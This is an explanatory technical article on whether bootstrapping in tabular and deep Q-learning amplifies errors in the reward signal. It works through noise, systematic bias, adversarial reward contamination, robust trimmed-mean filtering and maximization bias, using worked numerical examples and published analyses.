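# Does bootstrapping in deep Q-learning amplify errors in the reward signal?

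## Q-learning, deep Q-networks and errors in the reward

Q-learning, introduced by Christopher Watkins in 1989, is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The program, or agent, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. After every step, it corrects its estimate for the action it took, using the reward it received and its own estimate for the situation it has reached. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. A deep Q-network works the same way but uses a neural network to compute the estimates.

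In bootstrapping, an error in one estimate feeds into the next, so wrong rewards are an obvious concern. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a subsection on this titled "Errors can bootstrap into future errors". But any method that adds up future rewards also adds up the errors in them, so the harder question is whether the same wrong rewards do more damage to a learner that bootstraps than to one that never learns from its own estimates.

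### The update and its target

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the room it is in and its battery charge, the actions might be its possible moves, and the reward might be the grams of dust a sensor registers on each step.

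The agent is trained to obtain a large return, which is the weighted sum of all future rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less later rewards count. If the reward is always 1 per step, the return is 1/(1 − γ). This number is called the effective horizon, and it roughly measures how many steps ahead still matter. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

The Q-function assigns to each state s and action a the expected return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew it exactly could simply pick the action with the largest value in every state. Q-learning starts from arbitrary estimates and repairs them. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, the agent applies

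Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The bootstrapped target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the observed reward plus the learner's current estimate of the next state's value, discounted by γ. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the true Q-function if the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, visits each of them often enough and shrinks its step sizes suitably. Later work bounds the error of such a table when some rewards are corrupt.

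Suppose the robot cleans the hall, the kitchen and the bedroom, collecting 1 gram, 0 grams and 5 grams, and then the run ends. Before the run, its estimate for cleaning the hall was 2, and its largest estimates were 4 for the kitchen and 3 for the bedroom. With γ = 0.9, the bootstrapped target for the hall is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. With α = 0.1, the hall's estimate moves from 2 to 2.26. This calculation doesn't use the 5 grams from the bedroom.

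The Monte Carlo return is the discounted sum of all the rewards actually observed, with no estimated value, which here is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. An n-step return uses n observed rewards and then one estimate, so the two-step return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.43. The table shows how each target for the hall changes if the sensor reads 1 gram too high, either in the bedroom or in the hall itself.

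| Target for the hall | Correct rewards | Bedroom reads 1 too high | Hall reads 1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, one step | 4.60 | 4.60 | 5.60 |
| Two-step return | 3.43 | 3.43 | 4.43 |
| Monte Carlo return | 5.05 | 5.86 | 6.05 |

An error in the hall's reward changes all three targets by its full amount. An error in the bedroom's reward changes the Monte Carlo return at once, discounted to 0.81 of its size, but reaches the bootstrapped target only later. If the sensor over-reads by 1 in the bedroom on every run, the estimates end up too high by 1 for the bedroom, 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.81 for the hall. A Monte Carlo learner ends up with the same errors.

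Suppose the robot repeats this route with a table, α = 0.1 and the same best action in each room, and a single bad reading adds one gram in the bedroom. The Monte Carlo learner's kitchen estimate rises by 0.09 immediately, and the error then shrinks by a tenth per run. With the bootstrapped target, the kitchen's error is zero after the bad run, peaks at about 0.035 nine or ten runs later, and then fades. Summed over all later runs, the kitchen's error is 0.9 in both cases, so bootstrapping here delays the error and lowers its peak without changing the total.

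Monte Carlo and one-step Q-learning targets also differ in their variance and in the behaviour they assume, which complicates any comparison of them. A Monte Carlo return varies more because it contains many random rewards. If each reward carries independent noise with variance σ², the noise in an endless return has variance σ²/(1 − γ²), about 50σ² at γ = 0.99. The one-step target includes the noise from a single reward, with variance σ², plus any noise left in the estimate for the next state, which may already average over many visits. A Monte Carlo return also reflects the actions the agent actually took, including random exploratory ones, whereas the Q-learning target assumes the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value from the next state on. The two targets can therefore estimate different quantities even when the rewards are perfect.

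### The deep Q-network

A table is impractical when the state is a screen of pixels. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, using the same algorithm and settings for each. It combines Q-learning with function approximation, which means that a parameterized function represents the values, so changing one estimate changes others. Most of DQN's other parts are there to keep this combination stable.

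The network takes the last four frames as input, since a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. It outputs a value for every action, so one pass gives all the values needed to compute the maximum. The version described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) has three convolutional layers, a layer of 512 hidden units and about 1.5 million parameters. Each update adjusts all of these parameters slightly to bring the estimate for the sampled state and action closer to its target. This also shifts the values of screens that look similar to the network. Networks are used for this generalization, but it also lets a wrong reward on one screen alter the values of others.

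Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would give the network long runs of almost the same example. DQN instead stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer that holds the last million of them, and trains on random batches of 32, one after every four new transitions. Each transition is therefore used about eight times on average, a figure that *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) also gives. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes replay as critical to DQN's success and reports a severe deterioration without it. Replay also means that a wrong reward enters a training target about eight times on average before it leaves the buffer.

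The target network deals with the circularity of bootstrapping. If the network that supplies the targets changes at every update, each correction moves the thing it was aiming at. DQN therefore computes its targets from an older copy of the network, with parameters θ⁻:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

In van Hasselt and colleagues' settings, the algorithm refreshes the copy of the network used to compute targets every 10,000 steps and holds it fixed in between. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that this slows the spread of instabilities and lowers the risk that the values diverge. It should also slow the spread of a reward error. Through the targets alone, an error in one state's value can move back only one state per refresh, though generalization inside the network can carry it faster. The delay doesn't stop the spread, because 50 million training steps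 allow 5,000 refreshes and the effective horizon is only 100 steps.

Mnih and colleagues also clipped every reward to the range −1 to 1. Game scores differ in scale. Rewards in Pong never exceed 1 in size, while eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600 points. Clipping lets the same learning rate work for all the games, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes in passing that it introduces a bias. The ghost and a much smaller prize both become +1, so the network cannot learn that one is worth far more. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* reports that a clipped reward function can produce qualitatively different behaviour. DQN as published therefore learns from rewards that differ from the game's own, even without faults or tampering.

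Finally, DQN clips the error term (the bracket in the update) to the same range of −1 to 1, again for stability. A transition whose target is 50 above the current estimate then changes the parameters no more than one whose target is 1 above it. An extreme reward therefore does limited harm in a single update, but an error that keeps recurring can still shift the estimate a long way over many updates.

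### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

The reward-channel error is the difference between the reward the learner observes and the true reward. The robot's dust sensor can produce this error in at least three ways, with very different consequences.

A sensor that reads a little high on one step and a little low on the next produces zero-mean noise. The average reward for each state and action stays correct, so the true Q-function does not change, and tabular Q-learning can still learn it with enough data. Until then, some estimates are too high and others too low, and the learner takes their maximum. The largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, an effect called maximization bias.

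A sensor that wasn't zeroed at the factory might add 0.01 grams to every reading, or a sensor might count carpet fluff as dust and over-read only in the bedroom. These errors are systematic bias. More data does not remove them, because the learner converges on the correct answer to a slightly different problem. How much that matters depends on whether the bias favours some actions over others.

The last case is arbitrary contamination, in which arbitrary values replace some share of the observed rewards, called the contamination fraction ε. For example, a sensor with a loose wire might give a correct reading on 99 steps in 100 and any value on the other. The size of the false values matters as much as their share. With ε = 0.01 and a false reading of 1,000, the average reward shifts by about 10. If the learner clips rewards to between −1 and 1, and the true rewards already lie in that range,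 the average can shift by at most 0.02. The errors also need not be random, because a person who controls when the wire comes loose can target the states where errors do the most harm.

One of these kinds of error can turn into another. For example, DQN's reward clipping can turn zero-mean noise into a systematic bias, even without bootstrapping. Suppose the true reward is 1 and the noise adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability. The observed rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1. After clipping at 1, they are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. A paper that reports adding zero-mean noise to a DQN's rewards should therefore state whether the noise was added before or after clipping.

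### Accumulation is not amplification

In the earlier example of the badly zeroed sensor, suppose the bias is 0.01 on every step, the robot cleans forever, and γ = 0.99, as in DQN. A Monte Carlo return includes the discounted bias from every future step, so its error is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. For the bootstrapped learner, let x be the error in its values once they settle. Each target contains the new bias of 0.01 plus 0.99 times the error in the next value, so x = 0.01 + 0.99x, which also gives x = 1.0.

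The error in the value is therefore a hundred times the error in the reward, but bootstrapping causes none of it. This is accumulation, the adding up of reward errors over future steps, which happens in any estimate of a discounted return. Amplification is the value error, or the loss of true return, beyond that of a learner without bootstrapping trained on the same corrupted rewards. In this example it is zero. Someone who looked only at the bootstrapped learner could easily report a hundredfold amplification, because a reward error of 0.01 produces a value error of 1.0. Amplification can also be negative under this definition. Since Monte Carlo returns are much noisier, zero-mean noise could plausibly affect a bootstrapped learner less than a Monte Carlo learner.

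The definition mentions both value error and lost return because values can be wrong without any loss of return. In a continuing task, one that never ends, a uniform bias adds the same 1.0 to the value of every action in every state, so the ranking of actions and the best policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) stay the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise would not expect overestimated values to worsen a policy if the overestimation were uniform.

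In an episodic task, where a run can end, the same bias can ruin the policy. Suppose the robot's only true reward is 1 for reaching its dock, which ends the run. If the sensor adds 0.02 per step, docking on the next step yields an observed return of 1.02, while driving around forever yields 0.02 × 100 = 2.0. The best policy under the observed rewards therefore never docks. This happens once the bias exceeds 1/99, or about 0.0101, however far away the dock is, so a bias of 0.01 is slightly too small to cause it.

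A negative bias can have the opposite effect and make the robot end the run too early. Suppose cleaning earns a true reward of 0.01 per step, so that an endless run is worth 1.0, and docking earns nothing and ends the run. If the sensor reads 0.02 too low, each cleaning step appears to earn −0.01. An endless run then appears to be worth −1.0 and immediate docking −0.02, so the robot maximizes its measured return by docking at once, and loses all of the true return. A Monte Carlo learner with the same sensor would also favor this policy, so even this total failure involves no amplification by bootstrapping.

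### What a decisive experiment needs

An experimenter could measure amplification by training two learners with the same network on the same corrupted rewards, one with bootstrapped targets and one with Monte Carlo returns, and then comparing the true reward each earns. Scoring them by the corrupted reward would be misleading, because a robot that has found a spot where its sensor wrongly reports high reward would score well even if its true reward were low.

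The experiment also needs to run both learners on clean rewards, since one may be better at the task. In an invented example, the bootstrapped learner scores 100 on clean rewards and 70 on corrupted ones, while the Monte Carlo learner scores 80 and 65. The bootstrapped learner loses 30 points and the Monte Carlo learner loses 15, which counts as amplification. An engineer would still choose the bootstrapped learner because it scores higher even on corrupted rewards, and someone who saw only the corrupted runs would wrongly conclude that bootstrapping is less sensitive to corrupted rewards.

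Van Hasselt and colleagues used a similar design to study a related question, overestimation. They changed only the target, kept the settings that others had tuned for DQN, and compared the networks' value estimates with the discounted returns that the trained policies collected. But they did not add errors to the rewards, and both of their targets bootstrap, so their comparison isolates the effect of the maximum rather than the effect of bootstrapping.

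At γ = 0.99, varying n in an n-step return is a weak test of the effect of bootstrapping, though it needs only a small change to the code. Increasing n from one to ten lowers the weight on the learner's own estimate only from 0.99 to about 0.90, although an error then needs about ten bootstrapped updates rather than a hundred to cross the effective horizon. A null result would therefore be little evidence about the effect of removing bootstrapping altogether.

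The hardest condition to meet is "the same corrupted rewards". Two agents that learn differently soon act differently, visit different states and collect different errors, so part of any gap between them comes from the data. Training both on one recorded set of transitions removes that problem but brings back an earlier one, because the Monte Carlo returns reflect the policy that produced the recording, while the bootstrapped target reflects the actions with the highest estimated values. An experimenter can avoid both problems by using both methods only to evaluate one fixed policy. However, this removes the maximum from the bootstrapped target, and the maximum may cause most of the amplification.

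## Tabular Q-learning when a fraction of rewards is corrupted

Tabular Q-learning stores a separate value for each state-action pair, so a wrong reward can affect other values only through bootstrapped targets. This separates the effect of bootstrapping from that of neural network generalization, and the tabular case is simple enough for exact results.

In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) analysed tabular Q-learning when the learner observes false rewards on a fraction ε of its iterations. They studied the synchronous version, in which a simulator supplies a fresh reward and next state for every state-action pair at each iteration, and the learner updates the whole table at once. The learner's estimates therefore do not affect the data it receives, which removes one complication in comparing two learners.

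### The process that the learner solves

At each iteration, a biased coin determines whether the rewards are genuine. With probability 1 − ε they come from the true distribution, and with probability ε they come from any distribution the adversary likes. Statisticians call this Huber contamination, after Peter Huber. If the true mean reward for a pair is R(s, a) and the false values average F(s, a), the learner observes a mean reward of

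R̃(s, a) = (1 − ε) R(s, a) + ε F(s, a)

Q-learning with suitably shrinking step sizes converges to the exact solution of a Markov decision process with the same states, actions and transitions but with mean rewards R̃ instead of R (Theorem 1 of the paper). The learner's data are exactly what this altered process would generate, so the classical convergence theorem applies, provided that the false values have a finite mean and variance.

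In the long run, random reward corruption affects tabular Q-learning only through the shift in each mean reward, e(s, a) = R̃(s, a) − R(s, a) = ε [F(s, a) − R(s, a)], which acts as a systematic bias.

### An example with five states

Maity and Mitra prove in Theorem 2 that the learned values can be arbitrarily far from the true ones, however small ε is. Their proof uses a process with five states. In state 1, action L gives a reward of d and action R gives −d. Either action then leads with probability p to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and otherwise to a final state with no reward. At each step, the process stays in the rewarding state with probability p and otherwise moves to a final state. Both actions therefore have the same expected return after the first reward.

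Let γ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and d = 1. A rewarding state has value 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82, so the discounted future value after either action in state 1 is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.82 ≈ 0.82. The adversary controls one reward in a hundred. It reports −999 for L and +999 for R, and does not change rewards in the other states. The observed mean reward for L is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 999 = −9.

| Action in state 1 | True mean reward | Observed mean reward | True value | Learned value |
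|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | −9 | 1.82 | −8.18 |
| R | −1 | 9 | −0.18 | 9.82 |

Both values are wrong by 10, and the worse action now has the higher estimated value. With false rewards of ±99,999, the values would be wrong by 1,000.

Bootstrapping does not cause this error. Only state 1 has corrupted rewards, and no state leads back to state 1, so no target uses a wrong value. The value error of 10 comes entirely from the shift of 10 in the mean reward. A learner that averaged Monte Carlo returns from state 1 would arrive at the same −8.18 and 9.82. The gap is unbounded because the false rewards are unbounded.

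The lost return, by contrast, is bounded here. Choosing R over L lowers the return by 2, whether the false rewards are ±999 or ±99,999. False rewards beyond ±99 are enough to reverse the choice, and larger ones only increase the errors in the table.

If we add a state 0 that gives no reward and always leads to state 1, its value is learned by bootstrapping. Its true value is 0.9 × 1.82 ≈ 1.64, but its learned value is 0.9 × 9.82 ≈ 8.84, which is too high by 7.2. The learned value of a state one step further back would be too high by 6.48. The error shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back, so it can grow only if other reward errors add to it.

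### How large the errors can become

The worst case is a reward error on every step. Let E be the largest absolute error in any mean reward, max |e(s, a)|, and let x be the largest absolute error in any learned value. The error in one entry has two parts: the error in its own mean reward, which is at most E, and γ times the error in the largest value of the next state. If no entry is off by more than x, the largest entry of a state can't be off by more than x either. Therefore

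x ≤ E + γx, and so x ≤ E/(1 − γ)

The badly zeroed dust sensor, with the same bias on every step, reaches this limit exactly.

A similar argument limits the loss of true return. For any fixed policy, the observed and true returns differ by at most E/(1 − γ), because the rewards differ by at most E on each step. The learned policy is best for the observed rewards, so its observed return is at least as high as that of the truly best policy. Its true return can be lower by at most 2E/(1 − γ), because the observed return can be up to E/(1 − γ) too high for the learned policy and up to E/(1 − γ) too low for the truly best one.

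The loss comes close to this bound in a process with one state and two actions. Suppose the true reward per step is 0.019 for action A and 0 for action B, and the sensor reads A too low by 0.01 and B too high by 0.01. The observed rewards are then 0.009 and 0.010, so the learner chooses B forever. At γ = 0.99 it loses 1.9, against a bound of 2. The bound is far from tight in the five-state example, where it is 200 and the actual loss is 2.

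Neither bound depends on bootstrapping. For a fixed policy, the expected Monte Carlo return computed from the observed rewards is the true value plus

E[e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …]

where eₜ is the error in the mean reward for the pair that the agent reaches after t steps. A learner that evaluates the same policy with bootstrapped targets settles where the error in each entry equals its own reward error plus γ times the expected error in the next entry. Substituting this equation into itself again and again produces the same sum. The two learners end up with identical errors in every entry, whatever the pattern of reward errors. The argument about lost return also makes no reference to how the learner found its policy, so a Monte Carlo learner that found the best policy for the observed rewards would lose just as much.

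In a table with unlimited data and fixed reward errors, then, there is accumulation up to the effective horizon and no amplification.

### Errors that change from one backup to the next

The result depends on the errors staying fixed. If every backup (an update of a state's value from the values of its successors) instead introduces a new error of up to δ, possibly with a different sign each time, the values still end up within δ/(1 − γ) of the truth, by the same reasoning as before. But the standard bound on the lost return rises to 2γδ/(1 − γ)².

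The extra factor comes from repeated wrong choices. An agent that compares two next states, each with a value wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ), may pick an action that is worse by 2γδ/(1 − γ). It may make an equally bad choice on every later step, which multiplies the loss by the effective horizon again. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 198, compared with 2 for a fixed reward error of the same size.

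A fixed reward error can't cause such a loss, because the learned values are exactly right for the process with the altered rewards. The policy collects the observed return that its values predict, and this is within E/(1 − γ) of its true return. When the errors change at every backup, there may be no process for which the values are right, and the agent can keep pursuing returns it never receives.

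The squared factor alone is not evidence that bootstrapping amplifies errors. A learner that alternates between Monte Carlo policy evaluation and policy improvement does not bootstrap, yet its standard error bound has the same form, 2γη/(1 − γ)², where η is the error in each evaluation. The bounds do suggest that changing errors could be a problem. A table with shrinking step sizes averages random contamination into a fixed error, whereas a neural network can make a different fitting error at each update.

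### Filtering the rewards

If the damage comes from the shift in mean rewards, better estimates of those means should repair it. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies this idea to the more realistic asynchronous setting, where the learner visits one state-action pair at a time and updates only that pair's Q-value.

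Their algorithm keeps a list of every reward observed for each state-action pair. At each visit, it splits the list in half and uses one half to set a lower and an upper cutoff. With ε = 0.01 and a long list, the cutoffs lie near the 12th and 88th percentiles. It moves any reward in the other half that is outside the cutoffs to the nearer cutoff, then averages that half. This average is a trimmed mean, and a single extreme reward has little influence on it.

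The guarantee for a trimmed mean holds only with high probability, so the algorithm also checks the estimate against a threshold that tightens as data accumulate. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the algorithm treats it as implausible and replaces it with zero. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the estimate instead of the observed reward in the usual Q-learning update. The bootstrapped part of the target is unchanged.

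The error in the resulting table has one part that shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T steps and another that remains however long the learner trains. Up to a constant, the remaining part is

σ√ε / [λ_min (1 − γ)]

Here σ bounds the standard deviation of the genuine rewards, and λ_min is the share of steps the learner spends on the state-action pair it visits least. The formula does not depend on the size of the false rewards, so an adversary gains nothing by reporting −999,999 instead of −999.

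The formula is more useful for showing how the error bound depends on its parameters than for estimating the size of the error. Maity and Mitra give about 100 as a sufficient value for a constant in their analysis. With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that makes the bound about 1,000 even before the division by λ_min. If the mean rewards lie between −1 and 1, no true value exceeds 100 in size, so even a table of zeros would have an error smaller than the bound.

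The simulations are more encouraging. In one, with 25 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.7, the adversary lowers between 0.1% and 1% of rewards by 10,000. Plain Q-learning has large value errors, while the filtered version settles near the true values. Theorem 1 predicts the plain version's errors. When 0.1% of rewards are corrupted (ε = 0.001), every mean reward falls by 10, so every value should fall by 10/0.3, or about 33. But this shift is the same for every state-action pair, so in the limit it leaves the best policy unchanged. The plot of value errors therefore overstates the eventual harm.

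Another simulation uses FrozenLake, a small game in which the agent crosses a frozen grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1. The adversary replaces this reward with a large negative number in 10% to 30% of successful runs. Maity and Mitra explain that such an outlier can, "via bootstrapping, propagate to many predecessor state-action pairs". It can, but a Monte Carlo return would carry the outlier to every earlier pair in the run at once. Even with the mildest settings (a false reward of −10 in 10% of successes), the mean observed reward for reaching the goal is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so any learner that maximizes the average observed return would do better to avoid the goal.

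Both learners in this comparison bootstrap, and they differ only in how they treat the reward. The runs are therefore evidence for filtering, but they do not show what effect bootstrapping has. The theory also does not cover these runs, because the published formula for the cutoffs would put the lower cutoff above the upper one when ε exceeds about 0.04.

### A limit for every estimator

The ICML paper proves that no method can remove the error entirely. In the worst case, every estimator of the true Q-function has, with probability at least one quarter, an error of at least a constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ). This holds for any amount of data, even if the learner observes every state-action pair at every step.

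The proof needs only one state and one action. Let σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, and consider two processes. In the first, the genuine reward is 10 about once in 400 steps and otherwise 0, so its mean is about 0.025. In the second, it is −10 equally often and otherwise 0, so its mean is about −0.025. The adversary chooses its false rewards so that the learner observes the same distribution in both cases: +10 on 0.5% of steps, −10 on 0.5% of steps, and 0 on the rest. More observations therefore can't help the learner tell the processes apart. At γ = 0.99 their true values are about 2.5 and −2.5, so any estimate must be off by at least about 2.5 for one of them.

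With only one state, no method can do better than estimating the mean reward and multiplying it by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This factor therefore appears in the lower bound only because the error in the estimated mean accumulates over the horizon, and it applies to every method, including Q-learning and Monte Carlo averaging.

The proof relies on genuine rewards that are rare and large enough to be mistaken for corruption. If each state-action pair always gives the same genuine reward, as in many games, the learner can instead take the median of the rewards observed for that pair. The median equals the genuine reward as long as more than half of the observed rewards are genuine, and Maity and Mitra show that the lasting error then disappears. But both the median and the trimmed mean need repeated visits to the same pair, and a learner that plays from pixels may never see exactly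 the same screen twice.

### Rarely visited pairs

The ICML paper's upper bound on the error contains a factor of 1/λ_min that its lower bound lacks. If the learner spends only one step in 1,000 on its least-visited state-action pair, this factor makes the upper bound 1,000 times larger. Q-learning may be more vulnerable to corrupted rewards when it rarely visits some pairs, or the proof may overestimate the error.

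*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, July 2026) removes the factor by changing the algorithm. The learner divides its run into long batches and updates the table only at the end of each one, using a trimmed mean of the rewards for every state-action pair. In a run of 100 million steps at γ = 0.9, the prescribed schedule makes only 369 updates, each based on about 271,000 steps. When only rewards are corrupted, the lasting error is of order σ√ε/(1 − γ), which matches the lower bound.

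They attribute the improvement to the lower variance of updates that use many samples. Yet the original factor appears to be an artifact of the proof. Suppose the estimated reward for some state-action pair is too high by e at every visit, and the values of the next states are correct. Each visit moves the error in the pair's Q-value a fraction α of the way towards e, so the error settles at e whether the visits come on every step or once in 1,000 steps, though rare visits make it settle more slowly.

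The earlier proof instead adds a reward error for the state-action pair on every time step, but reduces old errors only as fast as visits to the pair correct them. For a pair that the learner visits once in 1,000 steps, it counts about 1,000 errors for each one that enters the table. Counting errors only on visits cancels this factor on average. A finer proof could probably also remove it from the original algorithm's error bound, without batching.

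Under Huber contamination, chance determines which rewards are corrupted, and the adversary chooses only their values. The factor would describe a real danger if the adversary could also choose which steps to corrupt. An adversary that could corrupt any 1% of steps could corrupt every visit to a state-action pair that takes up 1% of the steps, and no filter could then recover that pair's true reward. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) applies the same trimmed mean to federated Q-learning, where several agents pool their experience. It rules out this kind of attack by assuming that, for each pair, less than a fraction ε of the sources are corrupt.

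Such targeting can also make Q-learning's estimates differ from Monte Carlo averages for a time. Suppose that state A leads to state B, all true rewards are zero, and an exploring agent takes a certain action on 1% of its visits to B. Each time it takes that action, the adversary reports a reward of +100 and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning assigns A a value of 90, because its target uses the action in B with the highest estimated value. The average Monte Carlo return from A is only 0.9, because the agent rarely takes that action.

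The hundredfold difference comes from the maximum in the Q-learning update. A bootstrapped learner that evaluated the exploring policy would also arrive at 0.9. The Monte Carlo learner has recorded a value of 100 for the corrupted action, so once it starts to choose the action with the highest estimated value in B, its returns from A rise to 90 as well.

### Does the bias accumulate over time?

In the July paper, Maity and Mitra warn about bootstrapping. They write that a corrupted observation biases the learner's estimate of what follows, and that unless the analysis accounts for it carefully, "this bias might accumulate over time" and make the resulting bounds useless. They add that they reported this happening in their 2024 paper even when only the rewards were corrupted.

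The 2024 paper shows that plain Q-learning can have an unlimited error, but not that bootstrapping makes the error grow. Its Theorem 1 shows that the estimates converge to a fixed point, where they stop changing. Its Theorem 2 shows that this point can be far from the true values, but in the five-state example that supports it, no error passes from one state to another.

The July paper's own analysis also shows where the accumulation stops. If every update uses targets that are wrong by at most Δ, the largest value error x changes at each update to at most

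[1 − α(1 − γ)] x + αΔ

Each update shrinks the old error a little and adds a new one. The two effects balance at x = Δ/(1 − γ), and further training does not push the error past that level. The bias accumulates over the future steps that a value includes, as in a Monte Carlo return, rather than over updates.

The warning applies more strongly to the July paper's other kind of corruption, in which the adversary also falsifies the next state that the learner observes. The learner may then look up the value of the wrong state. One such mistake can change a target by an amount proportional to the effective horizon, and these errors accumulate over the horizon again. The bound therefore grows as ε/(1 − γ)² for falsified states, compared with √ε/(1 − γ) for falsified rewards. A Monte Carlo learner on a single continuous run would avoid this error because it never looks up the next state's value.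 This would be amplification by bootstrapping, but of errors caused by false states, and it can happen even when every reward is correct.

### Clipping and the size of the false rewards

The gap in Theorem 2 can grow without limit only if the false rewards can too, and DQN prevents this by clipping rewards to between −1 and 1. If the true rewards lie within this range, contamination shifts each mean by at most 2ε, and the general bounds limit the value error to 2ε/(1 − γ) and the lost return to 4ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, these limits are 2 and 4, however extreme the raw readings are. If the true rewards fall outside the range, the same limits apply, but with the value error and lost return measured on the task with clipped rewards.

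In the five-state example, clipping turns the false rewards of −999 and +999 into −1 and +1. The observed mean becomes 0.98 for L and −0.98 for R, so the values are wrong by 0.02 and the learner still chooses L. The adversary would have to corrupt more than half of all rewards to reverse the choice.

Knowing the range of rewards also improves estimates of a mean reward in general. The July paper shows that clipping samples to their known range leaves an error proportional to ε, rather than √ε when only the variance is known. This is consistent with the lower bound, because the proof of that bound needs genuine rewards of size σ/√ε. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, these are rewards of 10, which can't occur in a task whose rewards stay between −1 and 1. In the 2024 paper, Maity and Mitra mention a similar shortcut, ignoring any reward outside the known range, and note that it may fail when genuine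 rewards have no limit.

Even when corrupted rewards are clipped, they can leave an agent with none of the true reward it could have collected. Suppose that 1% of the docking robot's rewards are false, and that the false rewards are +1 while it drives around and −1 when it docks. Docking on the next step then has an observed mean reward of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, while driving around forever has an observed return of 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. As with the sensor that read 0.02 too high, the best policy for the observed rewards never docks, whichever kind of learner finds it.

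## How the maximum turns reward noise into overestimation

Zero-mean reward noise inflates the Q-learning target because the target uses the largest of several noisy estimates, an effect called maximization bias. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger of the two estimates is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5, even though each estimate on its own averages 0.

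### A losing action that looks profitable

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate this with a two-state example in their textbook on reinforcement learning. In state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives 0 but leads to state B, which offers many actions. Each ends the episode with a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average, so the agent should go right.

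Suppose B has ten actions, the noise is normally distributed, and the learner has averaged the same number of rewards for each action. With one reward per action, the largest of the ten errors is, on average, 1.54 times the noise's standard deviation. Averaging n rewards per action divides this by √n.

| Rewards observed per action in B | Average error of the largest estimate | Average value of the largest estimate |
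|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The last column is also the average bootstrapped target for going left from A. This average stays positive until the learner has tried each action in B about 237 times.

A Monte Carlo learner updates its estimate for the left action using the reward that actually followed, which averages −0.1 whichever action it picks in B. Its largest estimate in B is just as inflated, and noise can still mislead it about which action is best, but it never uses that inflated estimate to update its values in A. The excess in A under Q-learning is therefore an amplification of the reward noise. A bootstrapped learner that evaluated a fixed policy in B would also avoid this excess, so the cause is the combination of bootstrapping with the maximum.

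In the textbook's simulation, Q-learning uses a constant step size of 0.1 and takes a random action on a tenth of its steps. It first learns to go left much more often than right, and even in the long run it goes left about 5% more often than is optimal.

### How large the excess can be

The classic calculation comes from Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the errors in the next state's values are independent and uniformly distributed between −c and c. If all m actions have the same true value, the target is too high on average by

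γc (m − 1)/(m + 1)

The probability that all m errors lie below x is ((x + c)/2c)^m, so the largest error has a mean of c(m − 1)/(m + 1). The update multiplies this mean by γ. The factor (m − 1)/(m + 1) is 1/3 with two actions and 17/19 with the 18 actions of an Atari joystick. With 18 actions and γ = 0.99, the average excess is 0.886c. If c = 1, the target would be 0.89 too high on average, even though the errors themselves average zero.

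This is the largest average excess possible under these assumptions. If the best action leads every other by more than 2c, noise can't change which estimate is largest, and the average excess is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected the excess to be near the maximum in navigation, where several moves often lead to almost equally good places, and near zero in games with few good moves. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports the same pattern in a small decision process, where the bias grew with the standard deviation of Gaussian noise and shrank when the rewards for two competing actions were far apart.

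### How the next backup passes it on

Once the value of going left from A includes the excess, any state that leads to A uses that inflated value in its own target. With no further noise, the excess shrinks by a factor of γ at each step back, as the reward errors do in the tabular case. But every state with several similar actions can add its own excess.

Suppose every state has m equally good actions and every backup makes fresh errors between −c and c. Let k = c(m − 1)/(m + 1), and let x be the average excess in the targets once it settles. Each target contains γ times the excess already in the next state's estimates plus γ times the new excess from the maximum, so

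x = γx + γk, and so x = γk/(1 − γ)

With 18 actions, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, x is about 89. The equation is the same as for the badly zeroed dust sensor, with γk in place of the sensor's bias. Unlike that bias, which also accumulated in Monte Carlo returns, these errors average zero, so the average Monte Carlo return would still be correct.

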